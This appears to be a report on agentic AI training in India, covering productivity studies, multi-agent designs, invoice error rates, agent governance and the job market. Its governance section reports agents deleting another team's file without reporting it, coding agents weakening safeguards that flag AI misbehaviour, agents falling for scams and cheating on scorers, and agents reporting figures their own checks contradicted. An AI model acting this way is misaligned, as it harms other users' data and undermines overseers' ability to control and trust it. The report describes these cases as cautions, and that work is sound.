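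Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps in between, such as deciding what to build and approving it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights on AI effort A and human effort H, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Starting from A = H = 1, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but any weights would produce a ceiling. In the invoice office, for example, suppliers will still take three days to answer even if an agent can draft thirty letters to them in a minute.

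*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the order. To estimate AI's effect, the study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose use hadn't changed. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, so the doubling also includes the effects of other changes, which the study can't separate out.

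How the gain arrived matters more for training than its size. The order itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the rest came with continued use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Part of this pattern may exist because productive people have more occasion to use AI. Still, a graduate who uses an agent twice a month will probably gain little.

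This company was also an unusually good place to try AI agents. It set no limit on AI use, and spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, which a small Indian firm would find expensive. Gains were 44% in code projects started since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. An office with a fifteen-year-old purchasing system might also gain less.

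With more new code to review, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of changes to 21%, while the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. This is reassuring, but the measure is crude and would miss code that nobody understands.

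### One agent or several

Agentic AI for Everyone includes multi-agent systems, but for most tasks the evidence so far favors a single agent. *PACE* (2026) pools hundreds of comparisons. Multi-agent systems scored an average of 3.2 points out of 100 lower than one answer from one model, and scored higher in only 37% of those comparisons. A single study supplied half of those comparisons, and the gap shrinks to one point when each study counts equally. Multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points lower than one model that tries a question several times. Several agents also usually cost more to run, so they would need to score higher to justify the expense.

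Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation for questions that require several linked facts. They gave both designs the same budget of "thinking" text, and the single agent matched or beat the group. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem by which Z can't contain more information about X than Y does if Z depends on X only through Y. In the office, the reading agent passes on only a few set fields, so the matching agent never receives a note at the bottom of the invoice saying that five of the 50 chairs are free samples. A single agent reading the whole invoice might have noticed it. Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of all the text it has to read, or when the group gets more computing power.

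Extra computing doesn't always help either. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with three roles scored 0.739, the same as a single agent, even with two to three times the computing. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, reports gains of 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points for two multi-agent methods at comparable computing, though on exam questions, which don't require agents to change anything in the world.

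Dividing the work helps most when the parts don't depend on one another. *PACE* cites research in which several agents did better at financial searches that could run in parallel and worse at software and planning tasks with sequential steps. This fits Anthropic's internal research on multi-agent systems. The invoice office could give its 30 difficult invoices to 30 copies of the same agent and finish sooner. Splitting each invoice among three agents is less likely to improve accuracy, though it keeps the agents' permissions separate.

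*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models when many agents do better than one on a fixed computing budget B. Suppose an agent's edge over guessing grows as x^β, where x is the computing it gets. With N agents, each gets B/N and has an edge proportional to (B/N)^β. In the simplest case, the agents vote, and if their errors are independent, voting makes the signal √N times as clear. The combined strength then grows as N^(½−β), so adding agents helps only when β is below ½, meaning that extra computing does little for a single agent. If all the agents make the same mistakes, the √N factor disappears and voting gives no benefit.

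### Errors in 200 invoices

Shared mistakes matter for checking as well as for voting. Suppose the invoice office uses five steps, each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 90.4% of invoices (0.98⁵) come out right, so about 19 of the 200 weekly invoices are wrong. A check that catches 80% of those leaves about four wrong invoices.

In practice, errors tend to fall on the same invoices. A bad scan can cause errors in the supplier's name, the total and the account number at once. If the same 2% of invoices went wrong at every step, only four a week would be wrong before any check. The figure of 19 is close to the highest average possible with steps this accurate, which is 20, when no two errors fall on the same invoice.

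A check misses more mistakes when it shares the weaknesses of the work it is checking. A model that read a smudged 8 as a 3 will probably read it as a 3 again. If ten of the 19 wrong invoices are hard cases, and the check catches 40% of those and 90% of the other nine, about seven mistakes get through instead of four.

*TreasuryQA Bench* reports that most failures were wrong numbers, often off by one digit, and that agents tended to report the figure they had read even when their own check contradicted it. The office's software should therefore hold any invoice that fails a check, and not leave that decision to the model.

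*FinancialAuditBench* shows that errors cluster strongly on certain tasks. Every model attempted each of 45 tasks eight times, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, got 69% of its attempts fully right. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have been right all eight times on about 5% of the tasks, or two of them. It did so on 20 tasks.

An office can run an agent several times on last year's invoices to find the kinds it handles correctly every time, then send the other kinds to a person. But running the agent twice on a new invoice and comparing the answers won't expose a mistake it makes every time.

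Errors also cluster in time. If they were independent, most weeks would have between 11 and 27 wrong invoices before the check. But if a large supplier changes its invoice layout, 40 could be wrong in one week after a month with hardly any. By then, the person approving the invoices may have stopped reading closely. Even in an ordinary week, when four errors remain after the check, that person sees more than 45 correct invoices for each wrong one.

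### What governing an agent involves

The most basic risk is giving an agent more access than its task requires. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An agent that could delete only its own team's files couldn't have deleted that file. In a more serious case, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes.

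Hostile instructions, like the dishonest supplier's line about new bank details, are a separate problem, because an agent that follows them can do damage even with only the access it needs. *Agent Money Benchmark* measured how often agents fell for scams, which is a related problem. The rate was below 1% for the best models, but 28% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 31% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hidden instructions aren't quite the same as scams, so a model that resists one may still fall for the other. Learners who practice on whatever model is free may also be using one that is less safe than the best.

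Agents sometimes cheat without an outsider's help. They may tamper with whatever scores their work, or follow the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures this across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal reported. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. These rates come from particular scenarios and don't predict how often an agent would cheat on invoices. But an agent told to clear every mismatch by Friday could change the order from 45 chairs to 50 to match the invoice.

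Part of the remedy is to keep the agent from editing orders, and part is to check the records instead of relying on the agent's account of them. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task in which an agent matches six supplier invoices with orders and delivery receipts, and posts the ones that agree. In one version, the accounting system returns only the status "submitted" for the first posting, and the agent has to look in the ledger to find out what happened. In another, a receipt changes during the task because the buyer has rejected some units, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. Both versions would make good classroom exercises in checking records.

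Responsibility can become unclear even when everyone means well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in open-source AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. The eight-point gap disappears when the calculation weights contributors, so a few very active contributors may be causing it. An office could easily end up in a similar position, with a manager's name on 200 approvals that nobody read. Making one person responsible for each kind of decision helps, provided that person has time to review them.

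Indian officials discussed these questions at a roundtable during the February 2026 summit. It had one panel on business and another on policy, and technology, policy and legal leaders took part. Digital India's short account of the roundtable gives no recommendations, so an instructor who wants to teach students who should approve a payment above 100,000 rupees will have to work that out with them.

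### How long the skills will last

Agents are getting better at building software, including other agents, so some of what the courses teach may soon be unnecessary. Someone who spends 20 hours learning to connect blocks on a no-code platform may be able to get the same result in two years by writing a paragraph of instructions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) already tests whether models can build agents for a customer; one task is to screen 60 supplier invoices. People with little recent practice at building also seem to be benefiting. In He and colleagues' study, managers gained more than any other group, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software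 development. The study is OpenAI's own, but the trend is plausible.

The opposite view is that better agents make supervision more valuable, because each person has more work to direct and check. More than 10% of Codex users already run three or more agents at once at some point each week. At OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers there still criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". The low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found also supports this view, because when AI effort is plentiful but can't easily replace human effort, human effort limits how much work gets done.

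But AI can take over checking too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI now reviews more code than people do, and the number of changes that developers had to undo has not risen. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. If one person can supervise ten agents, supervision may become more valuable without creating more jobs.

For the next few years, the case for supervision seems stronger, mainly because organizations change more slowly than models. *AppSci-Bench* gives another reason. Its invoice task never states the rule for which invoices to stop, and the examples leave out several types of fault, so the model has to get the rule from the customer. Somebody in the office must know that rule and be able to explain it, which can be difficult when one clerk has applied it from memory for years.

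Knowledge of a particular platform will probably go out of date fastest. Knowing how to document a process, limit permissions and build a set of past cases to test against should stay useful for longer, whichever company's agent does the work. A student would probably benefit more from spending an afternoon finding the seven wrong invoices in a pile of 200 than from spending it learning a platform's menus.

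## Jobs and demand for agent skills in India

The Indian government hasn't measured how many employers would pay for skills in building or supervising agents. Business Standard reported that on August 10, 2026, about three weeks before the courses launched, skills minister Jayant Chaudhary told parliament that there had been no specific assessment of the demand for AI skills or of the gap in trained workers. The remaining evidence is job advertisements, company headcounts and surveys, many of which come from firms that earn money by recruiting or training people.

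### What an assessment would measure

To measure demand, the government would count job openings by role, city, experience and pay, and record how long each stays open. To measure supply, it would test the skills of a sample of workers and students. The gap is the difference between the two, usually given as a share of the openings. If employers have 1,000 openings for agent engineers and 450 people could fill them, the gap is 55%.

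The size of the skills gap depends heavily on what counts as supply. The Week's *Demand for Agentic AI skills surges* (2026) cites a report by the staffing firm Quess that puts the gap in agentic and specialized generative AI roles above 50%. Quess also expects companies to fill 30% to 35% of advanced AI roles by moving their own staff. For example, 1,000 posts and 450 outside candidates would leave a gap of 55%. If companies filled 330 of those posts with their own staff, 670 would remain for the outside candidates, and the gap would shrink to 33%. Quess may have allowed for this, but The Week gives no formula.

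India also lacks some of the data needed for an assessment. The official labor force survey sorts workers into broad occupational groups, so it can count software professionals but not people who build agents. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls for an Indian counterpart to O*NET, an American survey of the tasks and skills in each occupation.

### Advertisements for people who build agents

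The Quess report, published in January 2026, has the most detail on agent jobs and draws on more than 28,000 job postings. According to Deccan Herald, Quess put total demand for IT workers in 2025 at 1.8 million roles, so 28,000 postings would be about 1.6% of it. That figure is rough, because Quess may have analyzed a sample and some of the postings may have been for generative AI work without agents. Nobody seems to have published the share of all Indian job advertisements that name agentic AI.

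Few of these jobs are for beginners. About 20% of agentic AI hiring is early-career, and more than 70% is mid-senior. If the 28,000 postings were all agent jobs, around 5,600 would be open to beginners. NIELIT's internship, which admits undergraduates, could produce that many candidates by itself if it grew to a modest size.

The skills that employers ask for match the engineering course fairly well. Tool-calling and orchestration appear in 72% of the job descriptions, and retrieval-augmented generation combined with tools appears in 63%. LangGraph and two similar frameworks appear in 43%, and NIELIT already teaches LangGraph in its internship. But only 19% mention observability (the ability to see what an agent did and why), and only 8% mention safety and runtime guardrails. Employers may assume that a good engineer will handle these, or they may not yet have had an agent make a serious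 mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier.

Location could be a bigger obstacle for graduates than the syllabus. Bengaluru and Hyderabad account for nearly 62% of agentic AI hiring, and smaller cities such as Kochi and Jaipur for close to 10%. Most of these jobs are far from NIELIT's clusters in the North-East and Uttar Pradesh, so many graduates would have to move or find remote work. Quess expects remote jobs to make up 15% to 20% of advanced AI hiring.

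Some much-quoted growth figures are of little use to jobseekers. The recruitment firm CIEL HR reported that demand for agentic AI engineers had risen 260% in a year, according to Outlook Business (2026), which gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 100 jobs to 360 or from 10,000 to 36,000. CIEL HR's data includes more than 450 million postings from March 2024 to May 2026, so many that it probably includes other countries or repeated advertisements. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) reported that postings for these engineers, who adapt software on site for a customer, rose 1,807% in the year to June. Postings for a new job title can grow that fast when they start near zero, partly because companies rename existing jobs.

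### Ordinary jobs that mention AI

AI work is a much larger category than agent engineering. The job site foundit counted about 290,000 AI roles in 2025 and expected 32% more in 2026, according to Storyboard18's *AI roles cross 2.9 lakh in 2025* (2026). Foundit also reported that people with up to three years' experience got 18% of the 2025 roles, or roughly 52,000 jobs. If 1% of the 10 million people in Modi's training target looked for an AI job, there would be about two applicants for each of those jobs, not counting anyone who learned AI elsewhere.

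In June 2026 Quess estimated that India had 920,000 AI professionals, with 257,000 in core AI roles and 663,000 in other jobs with AI built into the work, according to Prokerala's *India's AI workforce reaches 9.2 lakh* (2026). Agentic AI for Everyone would suit the larger group better.

Job sites' figures differ on how common these mixed jobs are. CIO and Leader's *AI hiring is surging across India* reports that 14% of Indian postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI by January 2026, up from 8.9% a year earlier. The Pioneer's *AI skill demand rises over 17-fold in technology jobs* (2026) reports that Naukri, another job site, analyzed more than 300,000 job descriptions and found AI skills in 15.4% of those for technology jobs but only 1.59% of the rest. Even if half of Naukri's listings were for technology jobs, the overall share would be about 8.5%.

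The likely reason is that Indeed counts any mention of AI, including a company's description of its own products, while Naukri counts skills. Indeed's breakdown by occupation in Outlook Business' *AI-based Jobs Rise Across Sectors, 71% of White-Collar Employees Using AI* fits this explanation. AI appears in 18% of insurance postings and 11% of mechanical engineering postings, and it's hard to believe that one in nine mechanical engineering jobs requires AI skills. Naukri's figure is probably the better guide for an accounts clerk. It means that fewer than one in sixty employers outside technology ask for AI skills when they hire, though they might still value those skills in current employees.

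### What AI jobs pay

AI jobs pay far more than ordinary IT jobs at the start of a career, according to foundit data in IANS's *AI job salaries surge 23 pc since 2024* (2026):

| Experience | AI roles, rupees a year | IT and IT services, rupees a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 887,000–1,541,000 | 268,000–508,000 |
| More than 15 years | 7.1–8.9 million | 5.8–7.2 million |

The pay premium for AI roles is about threefold for beginners and 24% for the most experienced workers. A course is unlikely to triple a beginner's pay, because companies hiring beginners for these roles can choose the strongest graduates of the best colleges, who would have earned well anyway. Many of the jobs are also in Bengaluru, where salaries are higher. The 24% may be closer to the value of the skill, and Quess reports a premium of 20% to 28% for senior architecture and safety positions.

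Changes in pay are better evidence of a shortage than pay levels, since employers who can't find people usually have to offer more. AI salaries rose 12% in the latest year, while pay in IT services fell 1%. This is the best evidence in the job-site data that some AI skills are scarce, though foundit doesn't report how much of the rise went to beginners.

### Shortage estimates and who makes them

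CIEL HR puts the skill gaps in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity at 38% to 61%. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India faces 53–60% talent gap in GenAI and Cloud* that the staffing firm TeamLease Digital estimates a gap of 53% to 60% in generative AI and cloud computing. These estimates are close to Quess's, but all three firms sell help with finding scarce workers, so they benefit from a shortage. The estimates may still be right, since recruiters see unfilled vacancies every day, but none comes with a definition of a qualified person that an outsider could check.

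TeamLease's other figures give reason to doubt that courses will close the gap. It estimates that about 2 million IT professionals have had AI training, but that only 16% have AI skills. If the 16% refers to the whole technology workforce of 5.95 million, about 950,000 people have AI skills, and more than half of those trained do not count as skilled. Short courses may have taught them too little, or TeamLease may use a strict definition of skill.

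Employer surveys mostly collect expectations. The industry association Nasscom and Indeed polled just over 120 HR leaders at technology companies, and 97% expected people to work alongside AI continuously by 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *97% Of Indian Tech HR Leaders Predict Human-AI Collaboration By 2027* (2026). An HR leader loses nothing by agreeing with this prediction, and may look out of date otherwise. A leader who expects AI to be everywhere could also plan to employ fewer people.

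The same poll's questions about what companies already do are more useful. About 85% of hiring managers reported more hiring based on skills. Storyboard18's *Human–AI collaboration to shape work by 2027* also describes a move toward judging beginners on live projects, hackathons and portfolios. This suggests a graduate of the engineering course should bring a working agent to the interview along with the certificate.

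### Hiring in IT services and call centers

India ranks 123rd of 149 countries in overall exposure to AI, according to *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026). But its IT and back-office industry, which has about 5.4 million workers, has a disproportionate share of the jobs that language models could affect. If AI is reducing office employment in India, the effect should appear early in that industry.

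Employment in the technology sector is still growing. Nasscom counted 5.95 million workers in the year to March 2026, up about 135,000, a slightly larger increase than the year before, according to IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative*. But the combined headcount of the top five IT services firms fell by 6,981 after rising by 12,718 the previous year, according to HFS Research. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the biggest, cut 23,460 jobs during a restructuring, while the other four together added about 16,500.

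New graduates have had a much harder time. IT companies hired about 600,000 of them in the year to March 2022 and 120,000 in the year to March 2025, according to figures from the staffing firm Xpheno in Business Today (2026). Some graduates with offers have waited months to start. One of them, a Wipro recruit, built a website where others report whether companies have delayed, honored or withdrawn their offers. At Infosys, the share of staff aged 30 or under fell from 53% to 50.7% in a year, its lowest level in 15 years, according to Outlook Business.

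Agents can't explain most of this fall. The comparison starts at the peak of a pandemic hiring boom and ends in March 2025, when agents could do much less than they can now. People Matters' *TCS to Wipro* attributes the more recent stall in hiring to weak client demand and lower technology spending, as well as to AI. Recruiters also point out that fewer people are leaving their jobs, so there are fewer openings for newcomers. In Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026), Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, argues that the rising cost of AI and data centers leaves less money for hiring.

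*AI and Jobs* is the best attempt to isolate AI's effect. ICRIER, an economic research institute in Delhi, surveyed 651 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026 and interviewed industry leaders. It found no sign of mass job losses, but a modest and widespread slowdown in hiring, mainly at the entry level. Demand grew fastest for the technical and analytical jobs most exposed to AI. OpenAI supported the study, which is a reason for some caution, although the entry-level finding does not favor an AI company. The survey's date is a larger limitation, because agents improved a great deal during 2026 and firms might answer differently now.

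Official data from before 2026 also shows no general loss of jobs exposed to AI. Ahmed and colleagues found that India added about 2.4 million wage jobs for software, database and network professionals between 2018 and 2025. But growth was weakest in medium-skill jobs, and the median real wage fell by about 20% for technicians and associate professionals while it rose by 22.6% for professionals. A course that helped technicians do professionals' work could be valuable if employers then hired them as professionals.

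Hiring picked up in the autumn of 2026. *AI Skills Drive IT Hiring Surge* (Shinde, 2026) reports that Xpheno counted 57,000 open roles at IT services companies in September, the most since February 2025. Xpheno's co-founder attributed the increase mainly to pent-up demand after a slow period. Nearly 60% of the demand was for mid-senior and senior people, so new graduates have so far benefited less from the recovery than one might expect from the total.

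The evidence on call centers is thinner. Hiring in business process outsourcing and related services, which include call centers, was 24% higher in September 2025 than a year earlier, according to Naukri data in People Matters' *AI and Emerging Tech roles powered India's job market in September*. Naukri bases its index on new listings and recruiters' searches on its site, according to Industrial Economist's *White-collar job hiring grew 13 per cent in 2025*, so a call center that keeps replacing people who quit can raise the index without growing. CIEL HR estimates that AI now handles up to 70% of the work of resolving technical support tickets. That would be bad for beginners in support jobs if it were typical, but the figure is a maximum and could come from one unusually automated company.

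### The supply of learners

Indians enrolled in generative AI courses at a rate of 12 a minute in 2026, twice as fast as in 2025, according to figures from the learning company Coursera in Business Standard's *India's GenAI course enrollments double in 2026 to 12 per min* (2026). Over a full year, that would be about 6.3 million enrollments. Enrollments in courses on agentic workflows rose 238% from an unstated base. Many people take several courses, and others quit after the first video. Even so, far more people are starting AI courses than there are advertised AI jobs.

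Quality is a common worry. *India's AI training boom draws professionals seeking an edge*, published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA in July 2026, reports doubts about the value of these courses. In NDTV's *India Is Buying An AI Course Every 3 Minutes*, Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, complains that many courses repackage free material or promise to make someone an expert in two weeks. Online certificates typically cost 10,000 to 60,000 rupees, and advanced bootcamps can cost more than 300,000. Students can lose a lot of money on a bad course at those prices, which is a point in favor of a cheap public one.

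Providers mostly answer that learners should choose more carefully. Praveen Singh, who heads the learning app Aasoka, told NDTV that the large number of courses gives students more choice and that they should look for practical exposure at the right level. Prateek Shukla of Masai School, which sells training, suggests asking whether teaching is live and whether each student gets a mentor. This advice is sensible, but beginners can't easily judge a course's quality before enrolling. Providers could help by publishing outcomes for everyone who enrolled.

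Coursera's managing director for India, Ashutosh Gupta, said that people who show they have completed one of its short credentials get salary offers nearly 15% higher, according to Business Standard's *AI course sign-ups remain high, micro-credentials gain traction* (2026). In a Coursera survey in June, 94% of employers said that people with these credentials could command higher pay than their peers. But the survey covered employers who had already hired such people, and the learners' motivation could explain part of the pay difference, as in NSDC's survey. A certificate also distinguishes its holder less when millions of others have one. Ahmed and colleagues found that the wage premium for education in India is falling, and concluded that credentials alone aren't delivering the skills that employers value.

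### A shortage, or too few places for beginners

The case that training can fill a shortage rests on rising AI salaries, growing demand in the occupations most exposed to AI, and job descriptions that list much of what the engineering course covers. On this view, companies can't find enough people who can get an agent working reliably, and beginners are struggling because colleges teach them the wrong things. A good course would then increase hiring.

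The pessimistic case starts from the collapse in graduate hiring. If companies need fewer beginners because clients are spending less and AI is taking over routine work, a certificate may help one applicant get ahead of another without creating a job. All applicants would then need the certificate to keep up. The placement rates that training schemes often publish would be higher for certificate holders even though total employment had not changed.

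The official *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), which NITI Aayog wrote with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, projects that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create up to 4 million by 2031. The difference, 5.5 million jobs, is nearly as many as the whole sector has today.

The two accounts may be true of different people. Employers seem short of engineers with several years' experience and have more beginners than they want. A short course can teach an experienced programmer about agents, but it can't give a new graduate five years of practice. The shortage could get worse. In CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026), industry experts said that hiring so few graduates now may leave India short of experienced workers later.

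Better data could show how far training would help beginners. If employers badly need agent skills, they are likely to accept less experience, and the share of AI hires with up to three years' experience should rise well above 18%. Advertisements for junior agent engineers should stay open for a long time, and pay for these jobs should rise faster than pay for other juniors from similar colleges. If entry-level work is shrinking, IT hiring could recover fully while graduate hiring stays near 120,000, and junior posts would fill within days.

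Researchers could also test the certificate directly by sending employers pairs of similar applications, one listing the NIELIT certificate and the other listing only a comparable project. If 12% of applications with the certificate and 10% of those without it got replies, researchers would need about 3,800 applications of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The test would show whether employers value the certificate, but not whether it leads them to hire more people overall.
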